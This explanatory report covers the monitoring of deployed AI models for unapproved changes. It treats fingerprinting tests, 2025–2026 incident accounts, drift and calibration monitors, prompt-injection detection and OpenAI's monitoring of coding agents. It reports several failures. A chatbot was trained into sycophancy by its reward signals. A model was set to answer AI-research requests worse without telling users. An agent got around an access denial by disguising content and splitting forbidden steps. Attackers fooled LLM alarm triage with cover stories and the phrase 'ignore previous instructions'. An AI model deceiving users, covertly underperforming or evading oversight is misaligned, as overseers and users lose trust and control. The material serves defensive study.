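The border-input method aims to detect any change, however small. Its designers argue that even a new software library can break a customer's application or spoil a research result. Other methods ignore small differences. LLMmap, a system by Pasquini and colleagues, tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy using eight prompts, which its designers chose so that the answers stay stable across minor updates. Gao and colleagues took a middle course by accepting two levels of precision as legitimate.

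A sensitive test suits a researcher who needs to know whether an experiment ran on one system throughout. A regulator who used it to decide when to repeat an audit might have to redo the audit after every software upgrade. But a test that ignores such upgrades may also miss a small malicious fine-tuning. Sensitive tests are especially useful against backdoors, because fine-tuning usually changes a model's replies to unrelated prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may still notice that someone has altered the weights, although a backdoor in a LoRA adapter could change those replies too little to detect.

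All four tests work less well if the company, or an intruder on its servers, recognises the test prompts. Repeated requests containing only the letter "x" are easy to spot, and the server could answer them with the old model. Zhu and colleagues therefore use ordinary user questions. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat a check, and a secret set that changes over time. If the secret prompts show a change and the public ones don't, the company may have adapted to the public test.

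### Finding the cause of a change

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a detected change can reveal about its cause. The method measures simple features of many texts, such as length or emotional tone, and compares their distributions in earlier and later samples. With 22,000 texts per sample, word count alone was enough to detect when 3% of the texts came from a different model.

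They also had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews, one with its normal instructions, one with an added line calling it the saddest model ever, and one with an added line calling it the happiest. Both lines began by telling the model to ignore them. The individual reviews looked normal, but the test easily distinguished the three sets. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad line and to 0.48 with the happy line, so an auditor who saw only the second drop would probably have guessed wrongly what the added line said.

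Dima and colleagues state that their method can't determine why an application's behaviour changed. Developers can use it to detect that the model behind the application has changed, so they know to look there before searching their own code for a bug. The log-probability method likewise can't distinguish an infrastructure change from a new model.

A company's published version notes can explain a change. One of the eight changes found with border inputs was at Together AI, which reported in its notes for January 29, 2026 that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two other companies. Together AI had announced a replacement for that model on January 23, so the other companies may also have replaced it, but Together AI's notes can't confirm that. A matching date is also weak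 evidence that a change was innocent if an attacker knows the update schedule and can time tampering to match it.

Remote attestation would provide stronger evidence, because the server's hardware would sign a report on the weights and settings behind each answer. If the report listed the components separately, an auditor could see that only the system prompt had changed, not the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis make two proposals and consider only this one effective against a company trying to hide a change. But the company has to set it up honestly, and the systems for managing the signing keys at commercial scale don't yet exist.

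Neither source shows who approved a change or why. For that, an auditor needs the company's internal deployment log, which customers normally can't see. With the log, the auditor could match each alarm to an approved change, as administrators match changed files to change tickets. An alarm with no matching entry still wouldn't prove tampering, because a bug or a failing chip could also have caused it.

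## Three changes in chatbot behaviour in 2025 and their causes

In 2025 three AI companies had to explain in public why their chatbots had started behaving strangely. Anthropic blamed bugs in its servers for a decline in the quality of Claude's answers. OpenAI said ChatGPT had started flattering users because of an update the company had approved. xAI blamed an employee who had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Users could see the odd answers, but the companies held almost all the evidence about the causes.

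### Claude, August and September 2025

In early August some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Bug | Start | Models affected | Fixed or withdrawn | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
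| Servers overrated unsuitable tokens | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 to September 2 | Not published |
| A compiler bug dropped the likeliest token | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From September 4 | Not published |

The first bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more requests there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so a few people repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

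The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third bug had stayed hidden for months. To choose a token, Claude's servers rank the candidates by probability and ignore the least likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished at temperature zero. The compiler had made some steps of the calculation more precise than others, so different steps ranked different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. At certain batch sizes, this method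 sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. If "Paris" had a probability of 95% and the method missed it, the server would have to choose from tokens with a combined probability of 5%.

At first, Anthropic's staff could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The third bug could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

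The company's tests did not show the decline either. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and misrouting affects 0.8% of requests. If misrouting turns half of the eight affected answers from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone can easily move such a score by more than 1 point. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite a bad token. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

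Anthropic identified the causes from internal records and by reproducing faults, although it could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4. As in the Claude Code incident of 2026, the weights would have passed a check. Replaying answers on a trusted copy could probably have exposed the wrongly chosen tokens, but only someone with the weights could do that.

To outsiders, the stray Thai words suggested a fault in choosing tokens more than a general loss of ability, but they did not identify the particular fault. Later that year OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, sometimes switched to another language in the middle of an answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes this to a bug in software that forces the output into a required format, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI's Codex team had started investigating because of complaints about a general decline. They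 found no single large cause, but they did find several small faults, slightly worse results on some older hardware, and users connecting more and more tools to the assistant.

### The suspicion of throttling

Anthropic also had to respond to the suspicion that it was deliberately serving worse answers to save computing power, which a shortage of chips would have given it a motive to do. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the company had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

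Anthropic disclosed the bugs in stages. Its first notice covered a fault in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, called the notice notable because complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, reported two more bugs and denied that the company ever degrades quality intentionally. In its full account on September 17, Anthropic again denied reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

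The bugs can explain the complaints without any throttling, but they don't rule it out. Customers could have run the same test every hour to see whether answers got worse at busy times, but even a clear pattern wouldn't have proved throttling. The third bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, which vary with demand, so it could have produced the same pattern.

Anthropic gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the third bug, so outsiders could check that part of the account more directly. The figures for misrouted requests rest on Anthropic's own logs. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Anthropic instead promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

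### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and finished the next day. Users quickly complained of sycophancy, meaning that the chatbot flattered them and agreed too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

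*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's brief first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

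A change in the balance between signals can reverse which answer training favours:

| Answer | Quality | User approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

*All numbers are invented.*

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the new version said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results. It decided to release the version, which it later called the wrong decision.

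Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Four of them said users of the chosen version, known internally as HH, were more likely to return each day. The interviews support most of OpenAI's account but differ on what testers noticed. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the release, as the article's order of events suggests, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it described.

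Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but it dated from late March and was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A monitor that used the March version as its baseline might have flagged the April update but missed the flattery already present in March.

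Altman had announced an improved "personality" on the day the rollout finished, and users could tell from their conversations that ChatGPT had changed, but not whether the cause lay in the weights or the system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from the flattering version and compared it with the one in use after the rollback, finding changes that could explain the behaviour. However, OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday as a stopgap, so the changes Pliny found may have been part of the fix rather than the cause.

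The evidence for a training fault was in OpenAI's records of reward signals and experiments. Outsiders could question employees about it but could not retrain the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. OpenAI did not publish such a test and called its explanation an early assessment.

A year later, the company gave more specific evidence about a harmless oddity, the tendency of several of its models to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. The reward signal for that personality tended to favour answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets checked. During training, the habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. Only OpenAI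 could compare the answers with the rewards, though anyone could have counted the goblin mentions.

### Grok, May 2025

On Wednesday, May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that the country's government strongly denies. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) described such replies to questions about video games, baseball and the renaming of a streaming service. The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

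Late on Thursday xAI published a statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, saying that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated company policy and that whoever made it had bypassed the code review required for prompt changes. If this account is right, the incident was tampering by an insider.

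Grok's answers alone had already suggested that someone had given it an instruction. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and received a reply about white genocide. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response and had mistakenly made it appear too often. The investor Paul Graham thought it looked like a bug from a recent patch, and hoped it was not deliberate editorialising. Both explanations involved a recent change by people at the company, but nobody could tell from the answers who had made the change or whether anyone had approved it.

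Some people asked Grok what had caused its behaviour. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, quote a reply from before the company's statement that attributed the behaviour to an instruction from xAI. The reply was a useful lead because a model can repeat text from its system prompt, but a model can also produce a made-up explanation, and the text of a prompt does not show who wrote it. After the statement, Grok's output attributed the behaviour to a "rogue employee", which may have repeated the company's explanation.

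The decisive evidence would be the altered prompt, the log of who changed it and the record of the bypassed review. xAI published none of these and did not name the employee, so outsiders could not check whether the employee had acted alone or with a manager's informal approval. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had often made similar claims about South Africa. This added to the speculation but is not evidence that he was involved.

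xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The second promise addressed a weakness that had appeared before. In February an employee had told Grok to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that the person had not asked anyone for confirmation. An automatic comparison of the live prompt with the last approved version could have caught either change at once, provided the same employee could not also replace the approved version.

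Publishing the prompts helps outsiders only if the published text is the one that Grok receives. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks in a separate incident, xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's system prompt. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison proposed updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went into use.

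### Claude Code and Fable 5 in 2026

Later complaints about Claude made it harder to separate innocent faults from deliberate reductions in quality. In January 2026, an outside service that tested Claude Code daily reported a decline. Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, confirmed that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and removed it on January 28. The fault was in the harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools.

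The outside test was noisy. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, pointed out that the test ran only 50 tasks once a day and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, a daily score based on 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 300 tasks run five times, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points. Many drops in such a test's scores will be due to chance, although this alarm coincided with a real fault.

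Users often blame the model for faults in a harness. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined the development of five open-source harnesses and linked measured shifts in quality to individual code changes. The harnesses changed very quickly, with some projects publishing more than two releases a day. Outsiders could investigate this way because the code and its history were public.

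When Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026, users again suspected a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis of usage logs, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD. The analysis found that Claude had begun reading less of the surrounding code before editing files, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that Anthropic had recently hidden the reasoning from the display without reducing it. The drop in visible reasoning was therefore weak evidence that Claude was reasoning less. But hiding the reasoning would not by itself explain why Claude read less code before editing.

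Two of the three changes that Anthropic later disclosed, the lower default effort and the bug that cleared old reasoning, did affect reasoning. The company had lowered the effort deliberately, knowing from its tests that answers would be slightly less capable, and had announced the change in the product. It still maintained that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true if "the model" excludes the product's settings, but the distinction matters little to someone whose assistant has become less capable. The users who suspected a deliberate reduction were partly right, although the public evidence does not establish that a chip shortage was the reason.

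Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit that it had approved. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a policy of detecting requests about developing advanced language models and making Claude less effective on them without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The backlash began after people found the policy in the model's system card, a safety document that Fortune (2026) describes as 319 pages long. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. The limit was a safety measure, so it did not contradict the company's earlier denial that it reduces quality because of demand. But to a user, a weak answer caused by the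 policy could have looked like an ordinary mistake.

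## Runtime monitors of predictions and agents' actions

Companies can run monitors that check a system's inputs, predictions or actions while people are using it, so they don't have to wait for complaints like those about Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. A monitor may repeat its check every hour or every day for years, so even a small false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

### False alarms when nothing has changed

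Drift detectors, a common kind of monitor, compare the data that a model receives today with a reference set. An attacker can also cause the data to shift. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five drift detectors on about 30,000 records from the Adult Income dataset, each with 14 features such as a person's age. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the reference data, so every alarm was false.

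The population stability index (PSI) divides a feature's values into ten ranges and compares how many of today's records and reference records fall into each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features together. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell today's records from reference records and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds too often.

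The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm. The last column comes from a separate test with 200 records a day, in which Singh gradually raised people's ages by 20 years over ten days.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Days of real shift with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 46% |
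| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0% |

Only PSI raised alarms almost daily on small batches. Its formula is

PSI = Σ (a − r) × ln(a / r)

where r is the share of reference records in a range and a is today's share. By industry convention, a value above 0.2 raises an alarm, whatever the batch size. In a batch of 50, each of the ten ranges should hold five records, but chance can easily put two in one range and nine in another. Those two ranges alone contribute 0.055 + 0.047 ≈ 0.10, half the threshold. In larger batches the shares stay closer to their expected values.

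MMD avoided false alarms, but with its default settings it also missed every shift that Singh introduced. The KS test best balanced false alarms against missed shifts, although when ages rose by five years instead of 20, it raised an alarm on only 30% of days.

These counts include only alarms caused by random sampling. A real service also has weekends, holidays and new customers, so its detectors would probably raise more alarms even when there is no attack.

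### How false alarms add up

If a daily check has a 5% false positive rate and its results on different days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5%, and the average is 1.5 false alarms. A monitor that tests 14 features separately every day at the same rate runs 420 tests in 30 days and raises 21 false alarms on average.

The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test may then raise a false alarm only 0.05/14 ≈ 0.36% of the time. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. For a batch of 200 records, the KS test would require a gap of about 12.6 percentage points between the curves instead of 9.6, so it would miss many shifts between those sizes.

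Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity somewhat. However, the detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, and they include no detection rates with it. They are also based on a threshold of about 0.7%, not 5% divided by 14. The experiment therefore can't show how much the correction lowers sensitivity. The false alarm counts may be identical because the software had already applied a correction. Uncorrected tests at 5% should produce alarms on at least 1.5 days in 30, but the KS test never averaged more than 0.4 days.

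The correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, which a company can't know if it plans to monitor a model for as long as the model has customers.

### Anytime-valid monitoring

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often people check the result. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes one called PITMonitor. It tracks a model's calibration, which is how well its predicted probabilities match what happens.

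1. The monitor compares each outcome with the prediction. If a model gave a 90% chance that a parcel would arrive within three days, and it took exactly three, the monitor records 0.9.
2. It ranks this value among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. It divides the possible ranks into equal bins. Before each new value arrives, it spreads one unit of play money over the bins, putting more on those that have come up often.
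4. It multiplies the payoffs together and raises an alarm when the total reaches 20.

Suppose there are four bins, and the bin that comes up pays four times the money bet on it. The monitor bets 40% of its money on the first bin and 20% on each of the others, so its money is multiplied by 1.6 if the first bin comes up and by 0.8 otherwise. If all bins are equally likely, the average multiplier is (1.6 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 1, so the game is fair. If a change in the model's calibration makes the first bin come up every time, seven rounds multiply the money by 1.6⁷ ≈ 27, and the alarm sounds.

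Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. This limits the false alarm probability to 5% for the entire run, not 5% for each check.

Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, and a bet that started too early may have lost most of its money by then. PITMonitor therefore starts a new bet at every observation. The bet that starts at observation t gets 1/(t(t + 1)) of the initial unit, so the first gets a half, the second a sixth and so on, and all the shares add up to 1. The monitor doesn't have to track each bet separately, because the total follows a simple rule:

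new total = payoff × (old total + share of the new bet)

Later bets start with very little. The bet that begins at observation 100 starts with 1/10,100 of a unit, so it has to grow about 200,000-fold to set off the alarm on its own.

The guarantee holds only if the values in step 1 come independently from one unchanging distribution. A delivery model whose errors are larger every weekend would violate this condition, and the false alarm rate could exceed 5%. The guarantee applies to each stream of predictions separately, so a company that monitors 100 stable models could expect up to five false alarms. The guarantee doesn't limit how many real changes the monitor misses or how long it takes to detect one.

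Farran tested PITMonitor against seven other detectors on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. On average it took 77 observations to detect an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. One of the seven, ADWIN, did better in every respect, with false alarms in 0.9% of streams and average delays of 27 to 115 observations. But ADWIN limits the false alarm rate only within a single window of data, so its false alarms can accumulate in a longer run. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams, although Farran left all seven at their default settings.

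### Better, worse or just different

PITMonitor can't tell improvement from deterioration because it compares new values only with old ones. Suppose a model is overconfident, so outcomes often fall at the extremes of its predicted ranges. If engineers fix this with an approved update, outcomes will spread more evenly across the ranges, the ranks will shift, and the monitor may raise an alarm. A model that has always been overconfident to the same degree should rarely trigger an alarm.

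After an alarm, engineers can plot the recorded values to see what has changed. If the values cluster at both ends, the predicted ranges are now too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the ranges are too wide. The plot helps engineers decide whether the change is harmful, but it doesn't show whether anyone authorised it.

PITMonitor also adds every new value to its ranking, so a change that goes unnoticed long enough becomes part of the baseline. An attacker who makes a brief change, or waits until the monitor has a long stable history, is more likely to escape detection. The method needs the actual outcome of each prediction, which chatbot operators rarely have.

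Other methods are designed to ignore harmless shifts from the start. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average loss, a measure of its errors, has risen too far above the normal level. The method treats a shift that leaves performance intact as innocent and limits the chance that it will trigger an alarm. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild shifts, such as a clinic's patients becoming somewhat younger, and raises an alarm at severe ones. Both methods should produce fewer unnecessary alarms after approved changes. But the first would probably miss a backdoor that hardly affects average performance, and an attacker might evade the second by keeping each step mild, as with the traffic detectors that relearned their baselines.

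### A threshold that stops delivering its promised rate

Even a carefully chosen threshold can become unreliable when the innocent cases change. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a malware detector on three months of files and tested it on the following eleven months. Canale set the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another. At the higher rate, a company that scans 100,000 harmless files a month would get 620 false alarms instead of 100.

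The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, never fell below 0.9986 during those months. Canale therefore recommends monitoring the alarm rate at the threshold, which is also easier to measure because calculating an AUC requires someone to label the files first. But a rising alarm rate could also mean more attacks, so analysts would still have to inspect some of the flagged files.

A second test shows how strongly an innocent difference can affect a detector. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar set of tools. It gave 18% of this second group a score above 0.999, so raising the threshold would not have solved the problem. Another model, which used features of each file's structure, still separated these programs from malware almost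 perfectly. MalConv had apparently learned to recognise the tools instead of the malware.

### Prompt injection and ordinary maintenance

An AI agent works through a task in steps, such as reading an email, looking up a record and sending a reply. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might add a rule to a record of loan fees that every application requires sending the customer's details to a certain address. If the agent obeys, its remaining steps serve the attacker.

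*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a small detector that reads the log of such a run afterwards. The name refers to the agent's drift away from the user's task, which here results from tampering. For each step, the log contains the tool the agent used, its stated reasoning, what it sent to the tool and what came back. The detector scores the whole run between 0 and 1 and labels each step as benign, as the point where the attack entered, as serving the attacker, or as an attack that the agent resisted.

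Whether a step is innocent can depend on facts outside its text. Forwarding a document to a colleague is routine, but forwarding it to a stranger may be theft, so DriftNet also checks whether the email and web addresses in each action belong to the user's known contacts and organisation.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it on 1,722 artificial runs:

| Type of run | Runs | Flagged as compromised |
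|---|---|---|
| The agent obeyed a planted instruction | 775 | 763 (98.5%) |
| The agent resisted a planted instruction | 218 | 0 |
| Harmless, but contains suspicious-looking material | 204 | 6 (2.9%) |
| Ordinary harmless run | 525 | 8 (1.5%) |

A simpler detector based on keywords and counts flagged 17% of the runs in which the agent resisted the attack, because the planted text was still in the log. DriftNet flagged none of them, so the presence of an attack alone did not trigger it.

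Twelve of its 14 false alarms came from coding and web browsing, six from each. Three of the coding runs were ordinary maintenance, including installing security patches, running cleanup commands and inspecting logs. An intruder may also delete files and read logs after breaking in. In the web runs, agents opened outside sites for legitimate reasons, which triggered the same warning sign as sending data to an attacker's site.

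DriftNet scored 12 of the 14 false alarms above 0.99, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 would have removed only two of them. Ranking alarms by score would have put routine patching near the top. The misses were also far from the threshold, with 11 of the 12 undetected attacks scoring below 0.12. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise operators to treat the score as a yes-or-no decision unless they have recalibrated it on fresh data.

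DriftNet flagged 14 of the 947 uncompromised runs, or about 1.5%. Nearly half the test runs were attacks, so almost all its alarms were correct. If only 1 run in 10,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct by Axelsson's calculation.

The rates might also be worse on real logs. One language model generated all the runs, and some of the fictional people and companies in them appear mostly in attacks or mostly in harmless runs. A lookup table based only on this pattern would classify 86.9% of the test runs correctly. The pattern can't explain how DriftNet found the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of attacked runs, but it may have helped with the overall verdict. Nobody tested an attacker who knew about the detector and made the agent's actions look like maintenance.

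### OpenAI's alert counts

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports alert counts that OpenAI has published for the coding agents its own staff use. A monitor based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a severity level. Its input consists of the messages, actions and chain of thought, so it depends partly on how well the chain of thought reflects what the agent is doing. People then investigate suspicious cases.

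In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories, OpenAI's term for records of agents' runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and many of these came from deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious cases such as coherent scheming.

Even if all 1,000 alerts at the moderate level were false, the false alarm rate would be at most about 1 per 10,000 trajectories. This ratio is approximate because alerts are counted by conversation, and one conversation may contain several trajectories. An average of about seven alerts a day is also few enough for people to investigate properly.

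The report doesn't give the number of alerts that were correct, though. A moderate alert might have been a deliberate test, real misconduct by an agent, or harmless work that looked suspicious. The tests also make the monitor's record hard to judge because they add extra attacks. If, hypothetically, 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from tests and 100 from real misconduct, 70% of all alerts would be correct, but only 25% of the alerts from ordinary work would be.

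Behaviour that looks like an intruder's can have another cause. In one published case, an agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to a permitted method. It disguised suspicious content and split a forbidden operation into small steps so that no single step stood out. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording them made such incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them.

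### What the counts leave unknown about misses

Alert counts can't show how many cases the monitor missed. Suppose agents misbehaved seriously in 200 of 20 million trajectories. A monitor that caught all 200 and one that caught only 50 could both produce about 1,000 moderate alerts, if the other alerts came from tests and false alarms. The absence of alerts at the highest level could likewise mean either that no agent schemed or that the monitor failed to recognise scheming.

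OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported independently, as well as some they had not noticed. This is useful evidence, but employees can report only what they see, and misconduct obvious to a person may also be easy for a monitor to detect. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in unusual or local setups. That could still be tens of thousands of trajectories, and an agent or employee who wanted to avoid the monitor would have a reason to use those setups.

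The company acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in real traffic. People could estimate this by reading a random sample of interactions that the monitor passed. But if 1 in 100,000 contained serious misconduct, they would have to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding a single case. Planting known attacks takes much less work, but it measures detection only of the attacks that testers think of. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists both methods, in the form of tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic. It also describes a system in which probes of the model's internal values come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and finally people.

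### Innocent explanations written by an attacker

Screening alarms with a language model reduces people's work, but the model may dismiss real attacks. Canale measured this in a simulated company network where detection software raised about 33 false alarms a day. A language model read each alarm with its evidence and could close it as harmless.

| Who screens the alarms | False alarms a day | Detected attacks that disappeared from view |
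|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Counting only closed alarms would have made both models look excellent, since they removed about 90% of the false ones.

Attackers could also influence the verdict through text they controlled, such as the name of a program or the reason given for a request. Direct commands to the model, such as "ignore previous instructions", almost never worked. Cover stories worked better, such as one claiming that the engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. An automated attacker that could see each verdict and try again up to eight times got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases that the model had previously kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four attempts.

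To check such a story, a monitor would have to look up the repair in a record the attacker can't edit, such as a change ticket.

Canale's own remedy was to restrict what the model could decide. The highest-risk alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only when it reported high confidence. On three simulated networks, Gemini 4 decided whether to close the alarms for 25 detected attacks and closed none of them. On three new networks, it closed the alarms for 4 of 23 attacks.

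### Would the alarm have sounded without the attack?

A real log contains only what happened, so investigators often can't tell whether an attack caused an alarm or merely coincided with one. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) is a collection of medical data for which the answer is known. IoMT, the Internet of Medical Things, refers to connected medical devices.

They used recordings of 627 alarms from hospital intensive care units. Each recording has two signals that should agree, the heart's electrical activity (ECG) and the pulse measured with light through the skin (PPG). From these recordings they took 1,173 clean ten-second stretches and made dozens of attacked versions of each. Some attacks replaced part of the signal with an older recording, some added changes within a plausible range, and others pushed the signal outside that range. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins kept every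 original, so they could run the same alarm rule on both versions:

| Alarm on the clean signal? | Alarm on the attacked signal? | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | It created the alarm |
| Yes | No | It suppressed the alarm |
| Yes | Yes | The alarm would have sounded anyway |
| No | No | No effect on the alarm |

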